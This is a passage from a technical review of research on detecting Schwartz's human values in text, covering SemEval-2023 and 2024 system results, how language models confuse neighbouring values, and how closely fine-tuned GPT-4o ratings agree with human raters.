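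Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Rudolf Christoph Eucken at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, combined a similar inference model with two ordinary RoBERTa classifiers and reached 0.48. Honda and Wilharm (2023), in *Noam Chomsky at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, measured each argument's similarity to the names of the narrower values and gave it to the classifier as extra information. This helped most in the categories where their basic model had been weakest. Those categories tend to have few examples, so one would expect definitions to help there.

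A team from Hitachi recast the task as question answering. It fine-tuned two text-generating models, BART and T5, to answer one yes-or-no question per value about each argument. The system scored 0.51 on the main test and had the best result of any team on the newspaper arguments. Hitachi also tried zero-shot labelling, in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was given no training examples and prompted to reason step by step before answering. This was the competition's one notable zero-shot trial, and the organisers' overview mentions it without giving a score.

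Fang and colleagues' system, which added definitions, scored 0.04 higher than the baseline, which uses the same BERT model. It ranked below Balikas's system, at 0.46 against 0.55, but this doesn't show that definitions don't help. Balikas used a far larger model than the small, older BERT, so the gap reflects the encoder at least as much as the approach.

| System | Approach | Main | Nahj al-Balagha | *New York Times* |
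|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Smith, winning run | Average of 12 encoders, one threshold | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Adam Smith, second variant | Same encoders, a separate decision rule for each category | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| John Arthur | One very large encoder | 0.55 | – | – |
| Hitachi | Yes-or-no questions | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Rudolf Christoph Eucken | Inference model and two classifiers | 0.48 | – | – |
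| Epicurus | Inference from value definitions | 0.46 | 0.27 | – |
| Baseline | BERT | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Baseline | Yes to everything | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

A different system got the best score on each of the three test sets (0.56, 0.40 and 0.34). The run that won the main competition scored barely higher than BERT on the newspaper arguments.

### Which values were easy to find?

Scores varied much more between categories than between good systems. The table gives the best score that any submitted run reached in each category and an estimate of the category's share of the test set. The estimate is F / (2 − F), where F is the F1 score in that category of the baseline that answers yes to everything.

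| Category | Approximate share of test arguments | BERT | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 9% | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Security: personal | 34% | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Universalism: concern | 37% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Self-direction: action | 25% | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 4% | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Universalism: objectivity | 30% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Power: resources | 6% | 0.44 | 0.57 |
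| Face | 6% | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Humility | 5% | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Stimulation | 5% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Hedonism | 2% | 0.20 | 0.39 |

Schroter and colleagues found that their system did better on categories with more training examples. Rarity clearly helps explain the low scores of the four values at the bottom, but it can't be the whole explanation. Nature is not very common, yet it has the highest score. Systems also found power: resources and interpersonal conformity far more reliably than face, although the first is about as rare as face and the second is rarer.

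Wording probably explains some of this. People who argue for protecting nature tend to mention species, pollution or the climate, and people who appeal to wealth mention money. Arguments about reputation or humility have no such vocabulary. One team used logistic regression, a much simpler method than an encoder, and still scored 0.65 on nature and 0.69 on personal security, but zero on stimulation and hedonism.

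The choice of topics may matter just as much. Of the 1,576 test arguments, 1,266 come from the IBM collection, and these cover only ten conclusions. If one of the ten is about an environmental issue, a large share of the nature labels comes from a single debate, and the nature score is a poor measure of how well systems detect concern for nature in other debates. Scores for rare values are also unreliable. Only about 24 test arguments have the hedonism label, so finding one more raises recall by about four points, and the best-run column shows the highest score from many attempts, which favors lucky runs.

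Objectivity is unusual because answering yes every time scores 0.46, which is higher than BERT scores after training on thousands of examples (0.33) and higher than the best runs of 26 of the 39 teams. Schwartz left truth-seeking out of his list because it correlated with values on all sides of the circle, and Kiesel and colleagues suggest a link between this and the low scores. If people appeal to objectivity to defend everything from tolerance to public order, a system has no typical context to learn.

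Another, more mundane explanation is that objectivity was more common in the test than in training. About 30% of the test arguments have the objectivity label, but its two narrower values together cover at most 25% of arguments in the whole collection. A system that had learned to assign the label rarely would therefore miss many cases. The same shift helps the baseline that assigns every label to every argument.

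### What happens when the systems vote

Kiesel and colleagues also combined the submissions by voting. Their combined system assigned a value if enough runs had assigned it, and they tried different thresholds. In their earlier competition on detecting extremely partisan news, voting had beaten the best single system. In 2023, it didn't beat the best single system on the main test, and it helped only marginally on the other two.

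All of the top five teams found 44% of the reference labels on the main test, so a little under half of the labels were easy for good systems. Some but not all of the five found another 30%, and none found the remaining 26%. The share that all five found fell to 29% on the Nahj al-Balagha and 37% on *The New York Times*, but the share that at least one found stayed at about 74%.

The combined system's F1 stayed near 0.56 as the number of votes required to assign a value rose from one to five. At five votes, recall was 44%, which implies a precision of about 0.77. Even among the values that all five of the best systems assigned, roughly a quarter were not in the reference labels. Some of these will be mistakes that the systems share, since they were similar models trained on the same examples. Others may well be values that the annotators overlooked, and would be a good place to start correcting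 the labels.

The figures for all teams together are less useful. Only 6% of the labels on the main test were missed by every team, but with 39 runs there is nearly always one that assigns labels freely. Fewer than 1% were found by every team, mostly because the last-placed run, with an F1 of 0.01, found almost nothing.

### What does a score of 0.56 mean?

If a value category applies to 236 of the test arguments (15%), a system with precision and recall of 0.56 finds 132 of them, misses 104, and assigns the value to another 104 arguments that don't have it in the reference labels. Such a system is accurate enough to narrow down a large collection for a human reader, but its label on any particular argument can't be trusted.

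Part of the shortfall comes from the reference labels. For the category in this example, the system and the reference agree on 87% of arguments, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48. The crowdworkers' alpha was between 0.41 and 0.49. These figures are only loosely comparable, so they don't establish that the best system agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The workers judged 54 narrow values, which is harder than judging 20 broad categories, and the reference combines three workers' answers, so it should be more reliable than any one of them. The competition also had no human score for comparison, because nobody relabelled the test arguments to see what F1 a careful reader would get.

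Random labelling errors lower every system's score because no system can predict them, but consistent errors can raise scores. The training and test labels came from the same procedure and largely the same small group of people, so if those people overused the objectivity label, a system that learned to do the same would score higher. The 2023 scores therefore measure how well a system predicts the labels this procedure would produce.

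Comparisons between systems are still mostly valid when the gap in scores is large. The rise from BERT's 0.42 to the winner's 0.56 is real progress on the task as the organisers defined it. The gap between first place (0.561) and second (0.553) is too small to interpret.

### Why did scores fall on other sources?

The best scores dropped to 0.40 on the Nahj al-Balagha and 0.34 on *The New York Times*, neither of which had contributed training examples. Kiesel and colleagues found the results "very encouraging" given how different these texts are. Schroter and colleagues were more worried, noting that their system had learned from one very specific kind of argument. They doubted whether it could handle texts that nobody had prepared in that form.

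Some of the fall occurred because values are rarer in the religious and newspaper arguments, not because the systems understood those texts less well. An average category applies to about 15% of arguments in the main test, but only 7% in the Nahj al-Balagha and 8% in *The New York Times*. When a value is rarer, the same rate of false alarms makes a larger share of the system's labels wrong. If the system in the example above still found 56% of the true cases and raised false alarms at the same rate, its F1 would fall from 0.56 to about 0.43 at a frequency of 7%, and to 0.46 at 8%. By this rough calculation for one typical category, rarity accounts for over half of the winning run's fall on the religious arguments and about a third of its fall on the newspaper ones.

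The scores for individual categories on the Nahj al-Balagha fit this explanation fairly well. Adam Smith's second variant, the best system on that text, scored 0.62 on achievement in the main test and 0.65 on the Nahj al-Balagha, and achievement is equally common in both. Face is about twice as common in the Nahj al-Balagha, and its score rose from 0.30 to 0.58. Universalism: concern is far rarer there, at 6% instead of 37%, and its score fell from 0.76 to 0.26. If unfamiliar style were the main problem, the scores for face and achievement should have fallen too. The result for tradition does suggest a problem with the text itself, because its score fell from 0.64 to 0.51 even though it is about equally common in both sets.

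New topics alone are unlikely to explain much, because the conclusions in the main test were also absent from the training data. But religious teaching and pandemic policy may differ more from the training debates than those debates differ from one another.

Differences in labelling are harder to rule out as a cause of the lower scores. An expert reviewed the religious and newspaper arguments on which the crowdworkers disagreed, so these labels reflect that expert's judgement more than the training labels do. The share of arguments labelled as showing concern for justice and equality drops from 37% to 6%. This concern may come up less often in medieval sermons than in modern debates, or the expert may have been stricter and removed the label. A system trained on the crowdworkers' labels would lose points in either case.

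The *New York Times* set is also small, with only 80 arguments. Three of the 20 categories never occur in it, and the baseline scores imply that six others occur in one argument each. Finding or missing any one of those arguments changes average recall by about six points. On interpersonal conformity, Hitachi scored a perfect 1.00 and Adam Smith scored zero, entirely because of one sentence about the pandemic.

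## Do newer systems do better, and which values do they still confuse?

Newer systems do better on the 2023 arguments. In 2025, a system that combined a small trained model with GPT-4o scored 0.69 on them, while the 2023 competition's winner scored 0.56. Scores on the news and manifesto sentences of the 2024 competition are much lower and have risen less, from about 0.28 to 0.33. When language models choose the wrong value, it is often a neighbour of the right one on Schwartz's circle. For some pairs of values, the models mistake one for the other but rarely the reverse.

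### Why the 2024 scores are lower

Teams in the 2024 competition could label the ValuesML sentences in nine languages or in a machine-translated English version. About 14% of the sentences in the English version come from English texts. Yeste and Rosso report that the best English run, which their own team produced, had a macro-F1 of about 0.28.

This is half the score of the 2023 winner, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The 2024 systems labelled single sentences, which are often hard to interpret out of context, instead of whole arguments. The 2024 reference labels came from experts with stricter instructions, and the 2023 organisers used their own formula for F1.

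The most important difference may be that values are rarer in the 2024 data. An average category applies to about 15% of the 2023 test arguments, while an average value applies to about 3% of the 2024 test sentences. Assigning every label to every text scores 0.26 on the 2023 data and about 0.06 on the 2024 data.

Rarity lowers F1 here as it did on the religious and newspaper arguments, but more strongly. A system with precision and recall of 0.56 on a typical 2023 category would have an F1 of 0.28 on a value that applies to 3% of sentences, if it found true cases and raised false alarms at the same rates. The best 2024 score is also 0.28, but the exact match is a coincidence, since a real system would adjust its threshold to the new data. Still, rarity alone could explain a drop of this size.

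After the competition, Yeste and Rosso improved single models more by changing the threshold than by anything else they tried. A plain DeBERTa scored 0.282 with the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.315 with one tuned on the validation sentences. The same change raised a RoBERTa model's score from 0.267 to 0.309. Word-list counts, topic information and the two previous sentences each added 0.005 or less, too little to distinguish from the variation between training runs. Averaging three DeBERTa models gave the best result, 0.332.

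Yeste and Rosso also tried deciding first whether a sentence expresses any value. Their classifier for this step had an F1 of 0.73, which they consider reliable. However, about half of the sentences express a value, so always answering yes would score 0.67. Using such a classifier as a filter made the value labels worse: macro-F1 was 0.302 with the filter and 0.316 without it. If the filter wrongly removes a sentence, that sentence can't be given a value label later.

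### Context, definitions and model size

Systems in the competitions differed in several design choices at once, so it was not possible to tell from their scores which choice had helped. Yeste and Rosso varied these choices one at a time in a separate experiment on the 2024 data.

Each model received one of three inputs: the target sentence alone, the target sentence with up to two sentences on either side, or the document. For the trained models, the document input contained the marked target sentence and as much of the text around it as fit within a length limit. In every case, the model had to label only the target sentence.

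They also ran each model with and without extra guidance about the values. They wrote 58 short texts for this guidance: 19 definitions, 25 annotation guidelines and 14 explanations of how values relate or differ. One guideline, for example, is to use societal security for sentences about order, economic stability or national defence, but not for individual experiences of danger. For each input, a search program picked the two texts closest in meaning and added them.

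The trained models were two sizes of DeBERTa, with 184 million and 435 million parameters. The zero-shot models were Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion and Mistral Large with 123 billion. The zero-shot prompts always contained a one-line definition of each value, even without the extra texts. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over three training runs for DeBERTa.

| Model | Sentence | Sentence + guidance | Window | Window + guidance | Document | Document + guidance |
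|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base, trained | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.301 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| DeBERTa large, trained | 0.242 | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Gemma 12B, zero-shot | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Qwen 72B, zero-shot | 0.215 | 0.241 | 0.193 | 0.218 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| Mistral 123B, zero-shot | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.216 | 0.241 | 0.202 | 0.220 |

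Having the document as context helped both trained models, most of all with hedonism, face and tradition, where the smaller DeBERTa's F1 rose by 0.09 to 0.10. For example, readers may need to know about a scandal to see that a sentence about a politician's reply to a journalist concerns public image.

The zero-shot models all scored lower with the document than with the sentence alone, though the difference was small for Mistral. Yeste and Rosso suggest that models trained for this task can learn to use the surrounding text, while for zero-shot models it mostly adds unrelated material. A news article often mentions several values, and a zero-shot model may assign some of them to the wrong sentence.

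The larger DeBERTa did much worse with the window than with the sentence alone, which is hard to explain. The content of the neighbouring sentences is unlikely to be the problem, because the document also contains them and giving it to the model improved the score.

Larger models did not reliably score higher either. The smaller DeBERTa beat the larger one in every condition, and its score of 0.314 with the document and guidance was the best in the experiment. The best zero-shot score was 0.241, although Mistral has more than 600 times as many parameters as the smaller DeBERTa.

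Yeste and Rosso designed the experiment to isolate the effect of each choice, not to get the highest score. The plain DeBERTa in their threshold study still scored 0.315 with only single sentences and no guidance. That model was an earlier version of DeBERTa, trained with different settings. Document context and guidance clearly helped within the matched experiment, but their combined gain at most offset the differences in set-up between the two studies.

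### Why extra definitions help

The guidance raised the average score in every condition, by 0.013 to 0.030, but the gain for the larger DeBERTa with the document was clear in only one of the three training runs.

A model might improve because the two texts are relevant to the sentence, or because any text about values helps. To find out which, Yeste and Rosso repeated part of the experiment with two texts chosen at random from the 58. They retrained DeBERTa with these random texts so that it had the same chance to learn from them.

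Relevant texts helped Gemma more than random ones. Random texts raised its score by only 0.008 with the sentence and by almost nothing with the window or document, while relevant texts added a further 0.013 to 0.024. The prompt already defined every value, so additional general information about values made little difference.

For the smaller DeBERTa with the document, random texts did almost as well as relevant ones. The model scored 0.285 without guidance, 0.311 with random texts and 0.314 with relevant ones, and the difference between random and relevant texts was not statistically significant. Yeste and Rosso conclude that DeBERTa learns about the values from seeing the same 58 texts repeatedly during training, regardless of which ones accompany a particular sentence. This is plausible, but they did not train a model with texts unrelated to values, so some of the gain could come from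 training on longer or more varied input.

Based on the control, finding the right definitions for each sentence is worth the effort when prompting a model like Gemma, but a better search helps little when training a classifier like DeBERTa.

The added texts also make the model more likely to predict the values they name. In one article, a minister argues that maintaining living standards requires immigration. Given only that sentence, DeBERTa labelled it benevolence: caring. Given the document and two texts covering societal security as well, it correctly chose societal security. In the same article, a commissioner concedes that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. DeBERTa correctly labelled this conformity: rules without the added texts, but with them it wrongly added societal security.

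Such errors are nearly as common as corrections. Among the sentences whose labels changed when Yeste and Rosso added guidance, 23% became completely correct, 20% stopped being correct, and the rest were wrong both before and after. The search is also imprecise. When it used only the target sentence, at least one of the two texts it found named a correct value for 41% of the sentences that expressed a value, compared with 19% for random texts. When it used the whole document, the figure fell to 33%.

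Definitions helped DeBERTa most with benevolence: caring, stimulation and face. But some values remained difficult for every model under every condition. The best F1 was 0.18 for humility, 0.16 for self-direction: thought and 0.13 for interpersonal conformity. Humility occurs in only 30 test sentences, so its score is unreliable. Rarity can't explain the low score for interpersonal conformity, which occurs in 195 sentences, because tradition occurs in 196 and its best score was 0.46.

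One run in the 2023 competition scored 0.69 on interpersonal conformity, so the value isn't always this hard to detect. The wish to avoid upsetting others may be more explicit in arguments than in news, or the crowdworkers and experts may have applied the label differently. Nature, by contrast, scored highest of all the values on both datasets.

### Prompted models assign too many values

DeBERTa trained on 44,758 sentences from the same collection as the test, so it could learn the experts' labelling habits as well as the values, while the large language models received only instructions. The gap between 0.314 and 0.241 therefore does not show that text encoders are better than large language models at recognising values.

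Yeste and Rosso did not give the language models labelled examples or fine-tune them, and they describe the resulting scores as a floor. The three models were open ones released in 2024 and 2025, so the experiment does not show how the frontier models of 2026 would perform. Each model size came from a different family, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between the models.

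Yeste and Rosso's single-sentence study partly fills the gap by testing four small language models (7 to 9 billion parameters) with several prompts, up to 20 examples and, for one model, fine-tuning. The best combination of prompt, examples and filter for a single model scored 0.238, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.236. Combining the two raised the score to 0.277, well below the DeBERTa ensemble's 0.332. The study ran all the models in compressed form on one consumer graphics card, so larger models might gain more from examples or fine-tuning.

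The wording of the prompt greatly affected some of these models' scores. On the validation sentences, Ministral 8B scored between 0.087 and 0.177 across prompts, and Gemma 2 9B between 0.176 and 0.215. A prompt with a short definition of each value worked best for three of the four models. A low score from one prompt is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do.

*Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-72B on single sentences, giving it definitions of all 19 values. Its macro-F1 was 0.243, compared with 0.293 for a trained DeBERTa. Some of the errors may come from assigning too many values, since Qwen averaged 1.07 per sentence and DeBERTa 0.80, compared with 0.58 in the reference.

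These averages and the micro-F1 scores imply that Qwen found about 39% of the reference labels (recall), almost as many as DeBERTa's 41%. But only about 21% of the labels Qwen assigned were in the reference (precision), compared with 29% for DeBERTa. Qwen's main weakness was therefore assigning values where the experts had marked none or only a more dominant one. Some of these extra labels may be reasonable readings that the annotation rules excluded.

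### A small model narrows the choice

In *EAVIT*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe a system that limits how many values a large model can assign. A small model they trained (Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters) first narrows the list, and a large model (GPT-4o) then decides only the uncertain cases.

The small model learned from the 2023 training arguments. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4o, wrote a short explanation of why each value applied, and the small model learned to produce the explanation along with the label. GPT-4o-mini also generated about 8,000 new labelled examples, many for rare values. Zhu and colleagues also trained the small model to recall the definitions.

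The system labels an argument in three steps:

1. The small model labels the argument, usually five times. Its answers vary because each run involves some randomness.
2. The system accepts a value if all five runs name it and rejects a value if none does.
3. GPT-4o receives the definitions of the remaining values, about three on average, and decides which of them apply.

Suppose the five runs label the argument that whaling is part of many cultures. All five assign tradition, two also assign interpersonal conformity, and one also assigns universalism: tolerance. The system accepts tradition immediately and sends only the other two values to GPT-4o.

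| System | F1 on the 2023 main test |
|---|---|
| Winner of the 2023 competition | 0.56 |
| Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 with the additional training | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o alone, four ways of prompting | 0.52–0.58 |
| Both models combined | 0.69 |

The combination scored 0.11 higher than the better of its two parts, which suggests that the models make different mistakes. The design also limits over-labelling, because GPT-4o can't add a value unless the small model has predicted it at least once. The prompts use about 450 tokens (word fragments) per argument instead of 2,400 to 3,600, though this comparison leaves out the computation needed to run the small model five times.

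GPT-4o alone, with no training on the task, did about as well as the 2023 winner. On the 2024 sentences, prompted models did much worse than trained ones. These results come from different language models, but the datasets probably matter too. A model that assigns many values loses fewer points on the 2023 data, where most arguments have several labels. Zhu and colleagues did not test their system on the 2024 data, where it is much more important to recognize when a sentence expresses no value.

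They attribute the weaker results of asking GPT-4o about one value at a time to its tendency to answer yes, which they put at over 60% of answers. This figure is hard to reconcile with their reported accuracy of 0.89. Only about 15% of the possible labels apply in the test set, so a model that answered yes 60% of the time would be wrong at least 45% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to infer people's values from text. They gave GPT-4 the questionnaire answers of 20 people and had it write opinions in the role of each person. The values their system inferred from those opinions matched the questionnaire with 78% accuracy. But because GPT-4 based the opinions on the questionnaire answers, the result doesn't show that people's own writing reveals their values.

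### Using the circle to choose labels

Most classifiers predict each value separately, without using the relationships between values. If a classifier assigns both power: dominance and universalism: concern to a sentence, Schwartz's theory gives some reason to suspect that one of the labels is wrong. Yeste and Rosso used this idea to correct the labels from a trained DeBERTa model without retraining it.

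Their method considers different sets of labels for a sentence and chooses the set S with the highest score:

score(S) = Σ [logit(pₖ) − logit(τₖ)] + 0.1 × N(S) − 0.2 × O(S)

The sum covers the values in the set. For each value k, pₖ is the classifier's confidence and τₖ is the threshold. The logit of p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so the term in brackets is positive when the confidence is above the threshold. N(S) increases with pairs of values within two steps of each other on the circle, and immediate neighbours count more. O(S) counts pairs at least eight steps apart, which is nearly opposite on a circle of 19.

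The corrections are deliberately mild, so a sentence can still receive two conflicting values if the classifier finds enough support for both. Suppose the classifier is confident about dominance and also assigns universalism: concern, with a confidence of 0.33 and a threshold of 0.30. The evidence for the second label is then about 0.14, less than the penalty of 0.2 for an opposing pair, so the method removes it. At a confidence of 0.35, the evidence would be about 0.23 and the label would stay.

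The method changed about 2.5% of the test sentences. Macro-F1 was 0.293 before and 0.294 after, so accuracy did not improve. Yeste and Rosso had chosen settings that would keep F1 nearly constant and aimed instead for label sets that fit the circle better. They measured this with a score that is lower when errors fall closer to the reference values, and it fell from 0.563 to 0.548.

To check whether the theory itself was responsible, the researchers repeated the procedure with the values in random order around the circle, and again with distances based on how often values occur together in the training data. Neither version improved the result by more than 0.001, so the real order did make a difference, though a small one on a measure they had designed themselves.

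Building the circle into the training was less successful. One version gave no significant gain in F1, and a random ordering of the values reduced errors on the circle just as much. Another version, which treated neighbours of the correct value as partly correct, lowered macro-F1 to 0.165. When the prompt described the circle, Qwen assigned 1.50 values per sentence instead of 1.07, and its macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.243 to 0.240.

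In the study, about 51% of DeBERTa's false labels were opposite to every reference value, but this figure can't show which values the model mistakes for which, or whether it mostly confuses opposites. The share is high given that only 4 of the 18 other values are that far from any given value, and the definition of the measure may explain it. Any label assigned to a sentence with no reference value trivially counts as opposite to "every" reference value, and about half of the sentences have none.

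### Errors between neighbouring values

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* measures such confusions directly, using texts that each have one main value from Schwartz's list of ten. It tests 21 language models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value. For example, a text saying that people should study and gain knowledge independently has the reference label self-direction. Each model received the names of the ten values without definitions and ranked the three that fitted best. The main analysis excludes one model because only 58% of its answers contained a usable first choice.

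The remaining 20 models picked the correct value first 68.3% of the time and included it among their three choices 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, picked the correct value first 85.9% of the time.

These texts were probably easier to classify than ordinary ones because of how the researchers selected them. They began with 70,649 texts, mostly messages on sensitive topics or messages labelled inappropriate in an earlier dataset. ValueLlama, a language model specialised in measuring values, labelled them all, and GPT-4.1-mini labelled 43,165 of them again. The two models agreed on 14,516 of those, about a third. From these, the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value, with a limit on how many could come from one source. This removed most of the texts whose main value was unclear and those in which GPT-4.1-mini found no value.

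Two people annotated each text. For 95% of the texts, at least one of them chose the value that the two models had agreed on, and for 61% both did. The models' choice remained the reference label even when annotators disagreed with it. Individual annotators matched this label 78.1% of the time, less often than Gemma 4 did. Language models may tend to agree with labels that other language models chose, so this doesn't show that Gemma 4 recognises values better than people do.

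The main results do not depend on the disputed texts. On the 611 texts whose labels both people confirmed, the models averaged 70.6% accuracy, only slightly higher than before, and all the main confusions remained.

When the models were wrong, they chose a neighbour of the correct value 50.9% of the time. Each of the ten values has two neighbours among the nine wrong answers, so random errors would give about 22%. For a stricter comparison that allows for models overusing certain labels, the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors. This kept the number of errors for each correct value and the number of times the model wrongly used each label the same. After shuffling, neighbours made up 24.4% of errors and opposite values made up 10.8%, compared with 6.4% for opposite values in the real errors.

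Schwartz's theory predicts this pattern, because neighbouring values share a motive and the same words can support both. A text about following safety rules contains evidence for both conformity and security, and the reader has to decide which is the main point. When the models wrongly chose a neighbouring value, the correct one was their second or third choice 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for errors further away on the circle. The models are therefore much more reliable for producing a short list of plausible values than for choosing a single label.

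### Why the direction of an error matters

The models mistake some neighbouring values for each other, while other confusions go almost entirely one way. Each percentage below is a share of the texts with the same correct value, across all 20 models.

| Confusion | How often | The reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism labelled as benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity labelled as security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
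| Tradition labelled as conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation labelled as hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

The researchers examined 62 texts in which at least half of the models made the same mistake. In 23, the models labelled universalism as benevolence, typically by treating concern for everyone as care for particular people. For instance, a demand that all children have access to medical care can be mistaken for a wish to help a particular child. In 11 texts, the models labelled conformity as security, based on the safety that a rule produces rather than the importance of following it. In nine, they labelled protective control as power.

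The prompt may have encouraged the mistake with universalism because it gave the models only the values' names. Schwartz limits benevolence to people close to oneself, but in everyday language it means kindness to anyone, so choosing it for kindness to strangers was a reasonable reading of the word. The researchers acknowledge that definitions might change the pattern. In Yeste and Rosso's matched experiment, adding definitions helped DeBERTa most on benevolence: caring.

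Errors that go mostly in one direction distort counts of how often each value appears. The 20 models labelled texts about universalism as benevolence in about 590 of 2,000 judgements, but made the reverse error in only about 58 of 2,000. Across all confusions, universalism received 5.8% of the labels although it was the correct value for 10% of the texts. Errors between stimulation and hedonism mostly cancel out in the totals, with about 364 in one direction and 290 in the other.

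When the models labeled a text as expressing universalism, they were correct 83% of the time, but they found only 48% of the texts that expressed it. A researcher could therefore use these labels to find clear examples of universalism, but would badly underestimate how common it is by counting them.

Merging the ten values into Schwartz's four higher-order groups removes some of these errors, since universalism and benevolence belong to the same group, and raises accuracy to 82%. But more than half of the errors cross from one group to another, and they don't cancel out. In the merged results, openness to change was 4.9 percentage points too high and conservation 3.0 points too low.

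A single correction would not solve this for all models, because their errors differ greatly. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma 4 made most of the common confusions relatively rarely. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, and Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Models from the same family were hardly more alike in their errors than models from different families. A researcher who switches models during a project would therefore need to check the new model's errors, even if both models come from the same developer.

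## How closely do machine labels agree with people?

How closely a model's labels agree with people depends on whether they are compared with one reader's labels, the average of many readers' labels, or the writer's account of their own values. Agreement with one reader suggests that the model could replace a single annotator, and agreement with the average suggests that it could replace a panel. Only comparison with the writer's own account shows whether the labels reveal anything about the writer.

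The most detailed evidence on the first two comparisons comes from Epstein and colleagues, who collected many ratings of the same social media posts.

### How 1,079 people rated posts from X

In May 2024, Epstein and colleagues recruited 281 American users of X, chosen to resemble the US population in age, ethnicity, gender and party. Each installed a browser extension that downloaded posts from their feed. The researchers filtered these posts and used GPT-4o's rough scores to choose 5,227 for people to rate. For each user and value, they drew a post with a score of at least 4 out of 6, so that rare values would appear often enough to study.

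In a second survey, 1,079 Americans each rated 30 randomly assigned posts from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. Together they rated 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post. Before starting, they practised on four invented posts with obvious values, then had to get at least two of four test questions right.

Asking about 19 values for each of 30 posts would take 570 questions, so the questionnaire branches. Raters first judge which broad groups of values appear in a post, then answer questions about narrower values only within those groups. For example, a rater who sees no conservation values in a post is not asked about tradition or humility. As a result, a disagreement about a broad group becomes a disagreement about every value inside it.

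The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. For each post, they ranked the 19 values from strongest to weakest in two sets of ratings and correlated the ranks. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Only the order counts, so two raters can agree perfectly even if one gives higher scores than the other.

| One person's ratings compared with | Mean rank correlation |
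|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.165 |
| One other person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 0.294 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned and personalised | 0.334 |

People agreed with each other only weakly, even after the training. The raters' comments help explain why. Two raters saw different values in a post about an American football player who publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher, though neither misread it. One saw caring and dependability, because "it's important to thank those who inspire us". The other saw achievement, because the story was about the player's success.

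Zero-shot GPT-4o agreed with human raters even less than the raters agreed with each other. Its rough scores from the earlier sorting suggest that agreement was worse for some values than for others. Raters gave an average nature rating of 3.08 to posts that GPT-4o had scored highly for nature, and 0.47 to the rest. For humility, the two averages were 1.43 and 1.35, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o's scores seem to reflect the raters' idea of concern for nature but not their idea of humility.

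Fine-tuning changed how closely GPT-4o agreed with people. The researchers took 1,000 posts with more than six raters each, kept the 600 on which raters agreed most, and trained the model to predict the average ratings. People then agreed with the model about as much as they agreed with the average rating of eight or more other people.

### Twenty-five questions about a reader

The personalised model predicts different ratings for different readers of the same post. It needs information about how each person reads, which Epstein and colleagues collect with 25 calibration questions. Each question shows a post and asks how much it reflects one value. For example, the post "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" appears twice, once with a question about novelty and once with a question about pleasure.

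The researchers chose the questions in four steps:

1. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which gave 570 combinations of post and value.
2. For each combination, the researchers subtracted the average rating, so that only the differences between people remained.
3. They used principal component analysis to find patterns in these differences, such as a tendency for people who rate one combination unusually high to rate certain others high or low as well. The 25 largest patterns accounted for 86% of the variation.
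4. From each pattern, they took the combination with the most extreme weight and made it a question.

With 51 people, there can be at most 50 such patterns, so the researchers needed half of them to reach 86%. This suggests that readers differ in many small ways and do not fall into a few clear types.

A separate random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, makes the final predictions for each value. It uses the reader's 25 answers and the fine-tuned GPT-4o's scores for the post to predict the rating that this reader would give. For example, if GPT-4o scores a Christmas post 3 for tradition, the forest might raise the score to 4 for someone who saw a lot of tradition in the calibration posts, and lower it to 1 for someone who saw almost none.

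The forests changed GPT-4o's scores most for humility, by 0.77 points on average, and least for personal security, by 0.34. People also disagreed most about humility and least about personal security, so the adjustments were largest where they were most needed. None of the 25 questions is about humility, so the forest must have used people's answers about other values to predict how they read humility.

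The questions are meant to work for new readers, but the test does not show how well they would. The researchers tested the forests on new posts, but the forests had already learned from the same readers' ratings of other posts. The forests also trained on individual ratings of 3,000 posts, while GPT-4o's fine-tuning used 600, so some of the rise from 0.294 to 0.334 may come from the additional data. Epstein and colleagues do not report results for a forest without the 25 answers, which would show how much the answers contribute.

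### Does the model beat people?

Epstein and colleagues conclude that people agree with their model more than with each other. The figures support this, but this standard is easier to meet than it sounds.

The fine-tuned model had an advantage over the people it was compared with because it learned from 600 examples of the group's average ratings, while each rater saw only a few practice posts and nobody else's ratings. A person who had studied the same 600 examples might also have agreed more closely with the other raters. The examples were the posts with the highest consensus, so the model learned little from them about posts that divide readers. The test posts were not selected for consensus, so the choice of training posts did not make the test easier.

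A model can also score well just by predicting values near the average. Suppose four people rate humility in a post as 0, 0, 6 and 6. A model that predicts their average, 3, has no error, while each person's rating is 4 points away from the average of the other three. The model therefore scores better than any of the four people, although none of them would agree with its rating.

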